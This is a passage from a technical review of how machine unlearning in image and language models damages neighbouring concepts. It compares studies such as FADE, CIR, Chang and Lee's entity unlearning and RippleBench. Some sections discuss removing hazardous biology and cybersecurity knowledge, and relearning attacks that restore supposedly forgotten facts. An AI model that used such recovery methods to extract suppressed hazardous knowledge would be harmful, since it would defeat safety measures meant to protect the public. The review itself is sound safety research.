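The ESD columns show why activation movement is a poor proxy for damage. On dog, ESD moved the neighbours' activations nearly as far as STEREO did, but it preserved 93.5% of the classifier's accuracy on them, compared with 1.8% for STEREO. On castle, ESD moved the activations further than STEREO did and still did much less damage. ESD's movement has a perfect rank correlation with $\hat\kappa$, but its neighbour preservation has a rank correlation of only 0.1, in the wrong direction.

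Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car as targets to fill the gap between castle and the original animal targets. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between $\hat\kappa$ and STEREO's neighbour preservation is −0.81, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For ESD it is −0.15. This difference partly fits the theory because the bound applies only to thorough forgetting, and ESD often left the target in place, erasing only 40% of trees and 61% of cars. The evidence therefore supports κ as a guide to the damage from an aggressive method, but is much less informative about gentler ones.

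The choice of neighbours also complicates the results. Dog's neighbours are all dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. If no prompt may produce a dog, the model has to lose labradors too, whatever its activations look like. *I-CARE* excluded pairs like these for that reason. The classifier treats "dog" and "labrador" as competing labels, so some of what the study counts as collateral damage is arguably successful forgetting. Including subtypes as neighbours can't explain the whole trend, because snake's neighbours are all snakes and STEREO preserved them better than dog's.

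Results on other models are sparse. On SDXL, ESD's neighbour preservation was 90.9 for cat, 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog. This follows the order of $\hat\kappa$ on that model, but three targets would fall in that order by chance one time in six. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, ESD cut neighbour preservation to between 35.6 and 40.5 on three targets, while control preservation stayed above 95. Wang and colleagues could not measure κ inside FLUX, but they applied the same estimate to one of its text encoders and found no overlap for any of the five targets. Unlearning can therefore badly damage neighbouring concepts even when their names do not overlap with the target's in that encoder.

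### Text similarity and the cross-attention layers

Other work finds that text similarity does track damage. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed the style "Abstractionism" from a version of Stable Diffusion trained to produce 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, then tested the model on other styles. Accuracy was lower for styles whose text embeddings were closer to that of "Abstractionism". They describe the negative correlation between similarity and accuracy as strong, but the result comes from one target, and they show it in a chart without giving a coefficient.

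They trace the effect to the matrices that bring the prompt into the image. In a cross-attention layer, a concept with text embedding $E(c)$ gets a key $W_K E(c)$ and a value $W_V E(c)$, which the image being generated uses to look up and retrieve information. One step of gradient descent on an unlearning loss for target $c^\star$ changes the key matrix by $-\eta\,\delta\,E(c^\star)^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal at the key. The key of any other concept then changes by

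$$\Delta W_K\,E(c)=-\eta\,\delta\,\bigl[E(c^\star)\cdot E(c)\bigr].$$

The distortion is proportional to the dot product of the two text embeddings. This dot product is the input-overlap factor from the general formula for linear layers, because the input here is the text embedding itself. Text similarity therefore measures part of the coupling directly, unlike in the later layers of a language model. Lee and colleagues confirm that keys and values changed more for concepts with more similar embeddings. Whether a changed key degrades the image still depends on the rest of the network.

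Their remedy is to project the unlearning gradient. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and a text-similarity filter keeps the closest. With the embeddings of these concepts as the columns of a matrix $C$, the method replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g'=\bigl(I-C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\bigr)\,g,$$

which removes every component of $g$ that lies in the space the embeddings span. The idea is the same as projecting away from retain gradients, and it slows forgetting in the same way, but it needs only the concepts' names. Keys and values depend linearly on the weights, so those of the listed concepts stay exactly the same as long as the optimiser's steps remain orthogonal to their embeddings.

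Lee and colleagues tested projection on sequences of 12 removals, each starting from the model left by the previous one. After removing styles or objects, they measured accuracy on the same 12 held-out styles and eight held-out objects. Projection gave the best accuracy on concepts of the same kind as the targets. After object removal, it did slightly worse on styles than two methods that don't take meaning into account. One updates only the most important weights, and the other merges models that have each unlearned one concept. When they removed celebrities from SDXL, merging did better than projection.

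Removing concepts one after another also caused damage that had little to do with similarity. Without any safeguard, the model lost unrelated concepts too, and after 12 removals it produced no meaningful images. Its weights had drifted much further from their original values than when Lee and colleagues removed the same concepts all at once. This was also true when they compared the two approaches over six removals with the same number of training steps.

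The replacement concept also matters, as it did with SPARE. The study used Concept Ablation, which likewise replaces the target with another concept. Replacing different targets with the same concept produced highly correlated weight changes. This suggests that similarity to the target can explain only part of the damage.

### Closely related breeds, flowers and birds

In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) generate images of every concept, average the CLIP image embeddings for each, and take the five concepts with the highest cosine similarity to the target as its adjacency set. Their unlearning method, FADE, trains a small set of added weights with three loss terms. The first makes the model's output for the target's name resemble the adjacent concepts more than the target, the second moves that output towards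 a neutral concept, and the third discourages changes to the output for the five adjacent concepts.

Existing methods preserved these neighbours poorly. ESD completely erased all nine targets (three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds) but left average accuracy on the adjacent concepts between 4% and 48%. After it removed the German shepherd, a classifier recognised none of the images of the Malinois, a similar-looking shepherd dog, and 60% of those of the golden retriever, down from at least 99% for both breeds. Across a wider set of concepts, ESD began to fail when a concept's similarity to the target reached about 78%, while a gentler method called SPM failed only above 90%.

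FADE kept accuracy on the adjacent concepts between 90% and 97% while erasing more than 99% of each target. This does not refute Wang and colleagues' bound, although FADE seems to achieve the combination that none of their 13 methods did. The bound requires forgetting under every prompt, and adversarial prompts still recovered the target breeds in 20.8% of FADE's images. Thakral and colleagues also had 40 people judge the results, and their ratings were lower than the classifiers' scores, with erasure rated successful in 52% of cases and retention in 70%. Still, FADE preserved adjacent concepts far better than the other methods in the same comparison, so a large part of the damage those methods do is not a necessary result of similarity.

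FADE trains on the five concepts nearest to each target, so good accuracy on those five is expected. Thakral and colleagues therefore tested the 100 nearest concepts, 95 of which FADE had not trained on, and accuracy stayed above 75%. Among the ten nearest, accuracy rose as similarity to the target fell.

The classifiers may exaggerate this trend. A small change in coat colour can make a classifier label one spaniel breed as another, but would never make it label a spaniel as a golf ball. Accuracy would therefore fall most on the nearest concepts even if unlearning altered every image by the same amount.

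Some of the damage reflected the literal meaning of words in a flower's name. After ESD or a method called Receler removed the blanket flower, the prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man. Both flowers were in the adjacency set, so image similarity had correctly identified them as vulnerable, but it didn't predict what the model would generate instead.

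### Whether these studies could detect distant damage

In the three studies, researchers mostly test for damage where they expect to find it. Wang and colleagues use three controls per target, drawn from a short list that includes cactus, jellyfish and melon, and require each to lie outside the target's neighbourhood. If removing a target ruined five out of 100 distant concepts, three controls picked at random from the 100 would include at least one of the five only 14% of the time.

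Even so, unlearning sometimes badly damaged the controls. STEREO's control preservation was 27 for horse, 32 for tree and 38 for fish, and for tree its preservation of the neighbours was not much lower (26.6). Measuring activations would not have revealed this damage. In a separate test on horse, with castle and car as the controls, STEREO changed the controls' activations less than any of the five other methods tested.

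Lee and colleagues test more distant concepts but average the results by kind, and their similarity chart for "Abstractionism" covers only other styles. If removing a style damaged one particular object, the chart would not show it.

The best evidence on dissimilar concepts comes from Thakral and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, a set of ten classes such as church, French horn and golf ball. ESD lowered average accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep from about 88% to 66%. This loss is large for concepts with little in common, though smaller than the loss among closely related concepts. The published figures are averages, so ESD may have harmed all of these classes somewhat or destroyed a few of them. FADE's largest average loss was 3.1 points over eight classes, so a single class could have lost about 25 points if the others had not changed.

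Detecting rare damage to distant concepts takes a larger sample and separate results for each concept. If 5% of distant concepts are badly damaged, a random sample of 59 distant concepts is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one badly damaged one.

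## Entity unlearning: damage that follows the form of the question

The image studies mostly changed only the name in a prompt. Questions to a language model also differ in form, and questions about unrelated people can share the same form, such as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether unlearning does more harm to questions about unrelated people that share the form of the unlearned questions than to questions about people connected to the target.

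### Three sets of neighbours

The main experiment removes knowledge of ten prominent people, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set has 150 questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia passages. Each of the three neighbour sets uses a different notion of closeness. The examples assume that the targets are J. K. Rowling and Stephen King.

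| Set | Questions about | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | People in a target's profession | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | 150 |
| Entity | People whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | 182 |
| Syntactic | Other people, in the form of the forget questions | When was Nelson Mandela born? | 212 |

To compare forms, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates, organisations and titles with a placeholder and calculated

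$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other, and $|s|$ is a question's length. Two questions count as similar in form if they score 0.75 or above, and as different if they score 0.4 or below. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" score 0.88. "What is X's date of birth?" asks for the same fact as the first question, but it is ten characters longer, so the two cannot score above 0.62.

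To build the syntactic set, they grouped forget questions of similar form, kept groups of at least three questions, and had GPT-4o fill the same forms with new names. The domain and entity questions all differ in form from the forget set. In every set, they kept only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning.

### The drop on each set

Chang and Lee used four unlearning methods without retain data. Two, gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), lower the probability of the recorded answers. IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know", and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer such refusals to the recorded answers. Chang and Lee tuned each method until the model's forgetting score rose from 0.30 to between 0.65 and 0.75.

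Utility is the average of four measures: word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, similarity in meaning to the model's earlier output, and factual agreement. The table gives the percentage of utility lost on each set, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Entity | Domain | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
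| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The syntactic set lost the most under every method, by about 8 points on average. It also lost the most in all eight settings that Chang and Lee list in a check on learning rates and training lengths. A higher starting point can't explain this, because the syntactic set also had the lowest scores after unlearning. Still, every set lost a lot, and the losses varied much more between methods than between sets.

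This comparison separates form from topic better than most, since the syntactic set shares only the form of the forget questions and the other two sets share only the personal connection. However, it lacks questions that share both, such as "When was Mark Twain born?", which matches in profession and form and would show whether the effects add together. It also lacks questions that share neither, which would show how much damage the methods do in general. Without the second kind, the 42% loss on Emma Watson's career could be due to her connection with Rowling or to general damage.

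The design also favours form. Mark Twain is close to the writers among the ten targets but not to the singers or politicians, so only part of the forget set concerns people like him. The questions in the syntactic set copy forms that occur at least three times in the forget set, possibly for several targets. Some of the extra damage to these questions may come from this repetition. The comparison would be fairer if each run removed one person and each form appeared only once.

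A second experiment, on TOFU's invented authors, doesn't clearly show that damage follows the form of the question. It uses Llama-2-7B-Chat, a forget set of 40 questions and two neighbour sets of 34 questions each. The paper's text and chart show the syntactic set losing more than the domain set, but its table of scores doesn't. In the table, the domain set lost 42% of its utility under gradient ascent and the syntactic set lost 35%. With DPO, the losses were 55% and 42%, and with NPO both sets lost about 61%. If the table's column headings were swapped, that would explain most of the contradiction, but the paper doesn't show which version is right.

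### Form or the kind of fact

Questions of the form "When was X born?" share a sentence pattern and ask for the same kind of fact, so a text encoder would probably place them close together. The result therefore counts against choosing neighbours by profession or by links between people, but it is weaker evidence against semantic similarity calculated on whole questions.

Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, kept those with three paraphrases that the original model could answer, and tested the unlearned models again. Questions from the syntactic set still lost a larger share of their utility than questions of a different form, although the average gap shrank from about 8 points to 5. They conclude that the effect goes beyond surface wording. If so, the paraphrases still resemble the forget questions mainly in the kind of fact they ask for, which is a matter of meaning.

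But the scores after unlearning hardly differ. With gradient ascent, the reworded questions scored 0.310 if they came from the syntactic set and 0.313 if they didn't. The syntactic set lost a larger percentage because it scored higher before unlearning, 0.702 against 0.617. On this reading, rewording removed most of the extra damage, so the wording did matter, but we can't tell from this test which of the two readings is right.

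Another comparison keeps the question forms the same and changes the kind of entity. With gradient ascent and IDK, utility fell least on questions about people, although all the targets are people and a human judge would expect those questions to suffer most. Gradient ascent reduced utility by 51% on questions about people and by 79% to 84% on questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. IDK reduced it by 77% on questions about people and by 86% to 91% on the other categories. DPO did not show this pattern.

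This may be weaker evidence against semantic distance than it looks, because the model scored lower on the non-human answers even before unlearning, at 0.575 to 0.655 against 0.770 for people. Weakly learned facts may be easier to disrupt. The published table also has errors. Its scores for the four non-human categories are identical to three decimals under gradient ascent and NPO, which is very unlikely for two different methods.

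Chang and Lee also tracked gradients during unlearning. As they ran gradient ascent on one set of questions, the gradients of other questions grew in length faster if those questions had a similar form. They interpret this as stronger mutual influence. But influence also depends on the directions of the gradients, and a question's gradient can grow simply because the model has become worse at answering it. The finding is consistent with their account but does not separately test the mechanism.

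### Each set as the retain set

Chang and Lee then added a retain term to each method, using either the ordinary training loss or the KL penalty, and trained it on one neighbour set at a time. The table shows the average drop in utility across the four methods, again calculated from their scores.

| Retain set | Retain loss | Entity | Domain | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% | 57% | 66% |
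| Entity | Ordinary | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Domain | Ordinary | 57% | 55% | 62% |
| Syntactic | Ordinary | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Entity | KL | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Domain | KL | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Syntactic | KL | 54% | 54% | 58% |

Training on the syntactic set protected that set best, by an average of 14.7 points over the other retain sets with the ordinary loss and 7.35 points with the KL penalty. Chang and Lee don't describe splitting each set into training and test questions, so much of this advantage may come from training on the test questions.

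The other columns matter more for choosing retain data. Protecting questions about unconnected people reduced the damage to the entity and domain sets by 4 to 7 points, even though the questions in those sets differ from the retain set in both form and topic. With the KL penalty, the syntactic set was the best retain set for all three groups. With the ordinary loss, retaining the entity set worked slightly better than retaining the syntactic set on entity questions, and equally well on domain questions.

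Individual results varied widely around the average. With gradient ascent and the ordinary loss, the model scored 0.535 on the syntactic set after training on that set, 0.239 after training on the domain set and 0.287 after training on the entity set. With NPO and the same loss, the scores were 0.374, 0.409 and 0.371, in the same order, so training on the syntactic set brought no benefit.

It is unclear why, under the KL penalty, training on the domain set hurt performance on the domain questions more than using no retain set did (62% against 57%). The retain term may have slowed forgetting, so that reaching the same forgetting score took harsher training. The difference could also be due to chance, since the scores have no error bars. With the ordinary loss, runs that used the syntactic set also forgot slightly less than those without retain data (0.675 against 0.714 on average), which may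 explain some of the protection.

### France and Spain

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) uses the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" to explain why unlearning one fact might harm another with the same form. A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Gradient-based unlearning weakens all of these at once, and other facts depend on most of them too.

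They report that unlearning the sentence also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. This figure is the cosine similarity between the parameter updates for the two facts in Llama-3.2-1B, so it estimates the coupling between them rather than measuring a drop in recall after unlearning. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients, so "84% as strongly" is accurate to first order only if the two gradients are equally long.

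This pair of sentences doesn't show whether the damage follows form or topic. Both use the same words in the same order, but both are also about the capitals of neighbouring European countries, and a text encoder would rate them as highly similar. Other examples in the paper, mostly from an appendix, separate form from topic better.

| Sentence | Cosine with the update for "The capital of France is Paris" |
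|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| German: Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist Paris | 54% |
| Spanish: La capital de Francia es París | 48% |
| The same fact in Russian | 16% |
| Portuguese: A capital de França é Paris | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

The four translations have the same meaning as the English sentence, but each is less coupled to it than a different fact in English is. If meaning determined coupling, all four would be near 100%. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' findings for Chinese and English. Sondej and Yang attribute the higher German and Spanish values to the words "ist" and "es", which resemble the English "is".

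Similar wording can't be the whole explanation, though. The Portuguese sentence looks almost the same as the Spanish one and contains the English word "capital", but its value is 4%. The model may tokenize the Portuguese words differently or have learned the fact less well in that language.

Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the Paris sentence does not disrupt false statements, even though they can share its form and topic. A wrong answer gives a different error signal, so unlearning one sentence need not disrupt another, even when their inputs overlap. Form seems to matter most when the sentence also requires the model to recall something true.

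Facts with no obvious connection to France still had small positive values, typically around 8%. Sondej and Yang point out that small effects could accumulate. If 100 removals each had an independent effect of 8%, they would disrupt an unrelated fact about eight times as much as a single direct removal would. They expect the real total to be lower because the effects overlap. Semantic distance would predict the fall from 84% for another capital to about 8% for salt and diamonds, but the salt and diamond sentences differ from the target in both form and topic, so they support neither explanation over the other.

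### Removing what the facts have in common

Sondej and Yang used a third capital to test whether the harmful part of the update is predictable. They identified the weights that the Paris update would change in a way that harms "The capital of Italy is Rome", excluded them from the update, and measured the remaining harm to Madrid. They compared this with the intended effect, which is how well the update carried over to "France's capital is Paris". The harm to Madrid was 33% of the intended effect when they filtered weights one at a time, and 5% when they excluded whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

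Rows and columns work better because a general feature in the incoming activations or the error signals affects a whole row or column of the update. Rome shares those features with Madrid even if the exact pattern of affected weights differs. The control is again another European capital, so the success of using rows and columns doesn't depend on form alone.

The full method, CIR, needs no such control fact. It collects activations and error signals from the forget texts and finds their mean and principal components (the directions in which they vary most). It subtracts these common parts, using 24 components for the activations and 36 for the error signals, and builds the update from what remains. This assumes that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the particular fact.

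Sondej and Yang tested CIR by removing hazardous facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then trying to restore them by fine-tuning on other facts from the same field. With the same unlearning loss and limit on general damage, subtracting the common parts reduced accuracy on computer security questions after this attack from 57.2% to 43.7%. They report that on biology questions, the complete method lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the competing method can have lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

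The results support the idea that shared components cause avoidable damage, but they don't show that those components represent form. Every sentence in the biology set is about hazardous biology, so subtracting what the sentences share may remove the subject as well as the phrasing.

### Relearning through a shared template

Benign relearning, in which fine-tuning on harmless data restores information that a model had supposedly forgotten, offers another way to compare form with topic. To first order, it depends on the same coupling as collateral damage, with the sign reversed.

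Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their target questions ask for an author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- The topical set contains the other questions about the target authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
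- The syntactic set asks for the full names of different authors, whom the model was never meant to forget.

The average Levenshtein similarity to the target questions is 0.23 for the topical set and 0.45 for the syntactic set. Recovery counts only if the model's answer contains the exact full name.

The syntactic set restored more names than the topical set under all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the syntactic set restored the names within a few updates, while the topical set restored none, even though it contains the forgotten names. The model was trained to write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in other answers and still did not give the name when asked for it.

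Yoon and colleagues also found that, in the unlearned model, the syntactic set had a higher cosine similarity to the target questions than the topical set did, both in the final token's hidden state and in the average loss gradient. Here the model's internal similarity follows the form of the question rather than the person it concerns. An embedding taken from the model could therefore predict damage to the syntactic set that a list of related people would miss. However, the measurements were taken after unlearning, and gradient ascent itself may have increased the similarity.

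Like Chang and Lee's questions, those in the syntactic set share more than phrasing with the target questions. They all ask for an author's name, and their answers follow the same pattern as the target answers. The experiment therefore separates the form of a question from the person it is about, but not from the kind of fact it asks for.

The proposed mechanism is that unlearning suppresses the wording that answers share, as well as the facts in them. "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City…" is a template, and the name at the end is what the model should forget. If ten answers share a template, each pass over them lowers the probability of its tokens ten times but of each name only once. Yoon and colleagues divided the average loss on template tokens by the average loss on name tokens. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the template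 more than the name.

Fine-tuning on the names of other authors then repairs the template, which lets the model produce the insufficiently suppressed names again. The same process would explain collateral damage to any retained question that uses the template.

### Varying the wording of the forget set

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues varied the template of the forget questions before unlearning. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each question in several ways, including changes to word order, and filtered the results for quality. This reduced the average similarity between the forget questions and the syntactic relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22.

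With the varied forget set, the loss ratio settled near 1, which means unlearning suppressed templates and names about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the syntactic set no longer brought back any names.

The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Each score below is the average of three measures (word overlap, probability of the correct answer, and a comparison of correct with incorrect answers).

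| Knowledge tested | Original forget set | Varied forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retained fictitious authors | 0.161 | 0.313 |
| Real authors | 0.401 | 0.485 |
| World facts | 0.606 | 0.610 |

The retained fictitious authors, whose questions are written in the same style as the forget set, gained the most. That fits the template account, but they had also lost the most. The varied set needed fewer steps to cause forgetting, so some of the improvement may come from shorter training. Comparing the two forget sets at the same number of steps, and at the same level of forgetting, would help to separate these explanations.

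More paraphrases don't always help. Sondej and Yang generated 20 sentences for each hazardous fact but used only three, because adding the others made unlearning worse. They suspect the first few were better written. They also found that leaving unnecessary text out of the forget sentences greatly reduced disruption, which suggests that the amount of shared filler matters as well as its variety.

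Another remedy keeps filler in the text but gives it less influence. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) concentrate unlearning on informative tokens. They separate these from structural tokens using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. They report that their method forgets more effectively and loses less utility than earlier token-level methods.

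### Whether the effect needs questions and answers

In the setup that Bushipaka and colleagues describe, every forget and retain example is a question with its answer. A language model that writes thousands of such pairs is likely to reuse the same forms and phrases, so *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests retention on questions that share the syntax or vocabulary of the forget set.

The sentences in the Paris example are all statements, so coupling through a common form doesn't require a question. But they are still much more alike than passages from a novel or a textbook would be, because they are short and each ends in a single answer.

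Yoon and colleagues looked beyond TOFU by re-examining BLUR, a relearning benchmark on which topical relevance had been found decisive. It covers hazardous knowledge, Harry Potter and famous people, with relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance. The amount of text varied, so a fixed number of passes gave some texts more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and used the best recovery reached during training, the relevant texts lost most of their advantage.

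Syntactic similarity is the proposed explanation for the remaining pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. Across all three subjects, the similarity scores lie between 0.18 and 0.23. For Harry Potter, the low-relevance text is "Lorem ipsum" filler, which has no English syntax, yet it scores 0.182, slightly above the 0.177 of the medium-relevance text about wizards and magic. At this level, the Levenshtein measure probably reflects chance matches between letters. The filler also restored forgotten answers about as well as the other two texts, which suggests that fine-tuning can undo some unlearning without overlap in topic or form.

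Chang and Lee also limit their conclusion to entity unlearning, and they did not test hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text. Jin and Ren compare word overlap with damage, but this does not fill the gap because their measure ignores word order and so would miss most of what makes two sentences similar in form.

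## Studies in which damage falls with semantic distance

Average damage usually falls with distance from the target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025), the largest test in language models, ranked Wikipedia topics by their closeness to hazardous biology and measured how eight unlearning methods affected them. Experiments on Wikipedia passages and image classifiers found the same trend. These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations that Jin and Ren found in fine-tuning, because average damage can fall steadily with distance even if it varies widely among topics at the same distance.

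### Ranking 70,000 topics

Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, name the main topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, which gave 584 distinct topics such as anthrax and gene drives. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the closest embeddings and used each article's rank as its distance from the topic. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The full set has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

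The list for influenza B virus shows what the positions mean.

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

The embeddings come from a separate text encoder. To check the encoder's ranking against human judgement, Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. On the easier biology topics, 61.7% of answers agreed with the ranking and 14.8% disagreed; in the rest, workers called the two topics equally close or didn't know them. Agreement was between 85% and 97% when one topic ranked in the top ten and the other far down, but only about 50% when both were distant. The ranking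 can therefore separate close topics from distant ones, but differences in rank among distant topics mean little.

Position also depends on how extensively Wikipedia covers a subject. The 400th article for influenza may still be closely related to it, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off topic. Names with several meanings also cause errors. The article closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

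### The average trend

All eight methods clearly reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the topics closest to the targets, and the loss was generally smaller on more distant topics. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, cut accuracy on the closest topics by more than 25% relative to the original model. They also did the most damage far from the targets. RR and PB&J, two methods that act on the model's activations, did less damage near the targets and left accuracy on distant topics close to its original level.

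Rinberg and colleagues also tested each method at eight points during unlearning. Methods that caused more forgetting near the targets also tended to cause more at positions 50 and 500. Damage to a distant topic therefore depends on the strength of the method as well as on the distance. For one method, ELM, they compared four model families and found that accuracy losses followed nearly the same curve in each. They conclude that the curve depends more on the method than on the model, though using the same questions for all four would also make the curves more alike.

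*PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found a similar trend when removing ordinary encyclopaedia text. They embedded Wikipedia passages with a separate text encoder, grouped them into ten clusters by topic, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions).

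They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages in the same cluster, and on passages in the other nine clusters. For each, they divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A ratio of 1 means no change. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest for the forget set and lowest for the other clusters. For Llama with gradient ascent, the averages were 5.20 for the forget set, 3.80 for the same cluster and 2.42 for the other clusters. NPO and UNDIAL had much weaker effects, with ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 even on the forget set.

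Su and colleagues discarded passages that did not fit clearly into any cluster, so the contrast between clusters may be sharper than in ordinary text, where many topics would fall between clusters.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* supports the trend, using a retrained model as the baseline. In one experiment, the researchers removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits. With both gradient ascent and random labelling (training on the deleted images with random labels), the digits closest to 9 in the model's representation lost the most accuracy compared with the retrained model. This comparison has only nine points, one for each remaining digit.

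In their larger experiment, they deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 object classes. The table shows accuracy on images where the model should still match a retrained model.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Couches in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
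| SalUn | 94.3% | 81.2% | 43.0% |
| Random labelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% |

Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing the images. It left overall accuracy on the retained images almost perfect, but the model stopped recognizing a quarter of the retained couches. Overall accuracy can hide this damage because couches are a small share of the images. The size of the local effect varies by method, and random labelling did no measurable harm to couches in the test set.

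The retained couch images are an extreme case of closeness because they show the same kind of object as the deleted ones. The researchers also sorted all images by similarity to the deleted couches, and again the unlearned model's predictions differed most from the retrained model's on the most similar images.

### How much damage remains at a distance

The trend is much weaker in Su and colleagues' accuracy scores than in their perplexity results. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent. The perplexity ratios differ slightly from the main results.

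| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for passages in the same cluster and by about 3 points for those in other clusters. This difference is too small to establish a trend by itself. The forget set was clearly damaged more than everything else. Loss on passages in other clusters rose about half as much as loss on the forget set, since the logarithm of 2.31 is about half that of 4.97. Gradient ascent used no retain data here, so much of the damage was probably general, with a smaller local effect.

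In the couch experiment, the rate of damage was highest near the target, but most of the damaged images were not couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so deleting half of the couches left 250 couches among 49,750 retained images. The model unlearned with gradient ascent misclassified about 650 more retained images than the retrained model did, and about 83 of them were couches. Some of the others may have been chairs or beds, which are also close to couches, but protecting the retained couches alone would have prevented only about 13% of the extra errors.

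RippleBench also seems to show damage to distant topics, but part of it may come from how the benchmark counts distance. An article can appear in the lists of several targets, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at every position, so each question appears at almost eight distances on average. An article about plague might be near the top of one list and 700th in another. Because the unlearning removes all the hazardous biology at once, damage to that article would also be counted at position 700, even though the article is very close to a target.

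Suppose that topics within 50 positions of any target lose 20 points and all others lose nothing. If 15% of the topics at position 700 in one list are within 50 positions of another target, the curve will show a loss of 3 points there. Rinberg and colleagues recognise that using each topic's distance to its nearest target would correct this, but they chose the simpler method. Damage may therefore fall more steeply with distance than their curves show, and be lower far from the targets.

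### The gap between the targets and their neighbours

The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that current methods suppress particular examples or wordings and leave the underlying concept largely intact. If so, collateral damage could be low partly because the unlearning is shallow, and someone could still get much of the hazardous knowledge by asking about a neighbouring topic.

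But this comparison uses two different tests. The WMDP questions measure specialist hazardous knowledge, while the new ones cover facts in encyclopaedia articles. The correct answer to the new questions is also C in 44.1% of cases and B in 37.6%. A model could therefore score 44% by always answering C, compared with 25% on a test with evenly distributed answers. Comparing how far accuracy fell on each test would be fairer than comparing the scores after unlearning.

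Rinberg and colleagues argue that the uneven spread of correct answers across letters does not affect measurements of change, because the original and unlearned models face the same questions. This holds only if unlearning does not change the model's preference for particular letters. If a damaged model switched to answering A whenever it was unsure, its accuracy could fall towards 10% without any further loss of knowledge.

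Some of the gap also comes from neighbours that aren't very close. The gap shrinks substantially when Rinberg and colleagues group the topics by cosine distance instead of list position. Accuracy on each question stays the same, so the regrouping must account for the change. Grouping by position counts the first article in every list as close, even if the best match is an album named after a herbicide, whereas cosine distance can place that article further away.

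### Predicting damage before unlearning

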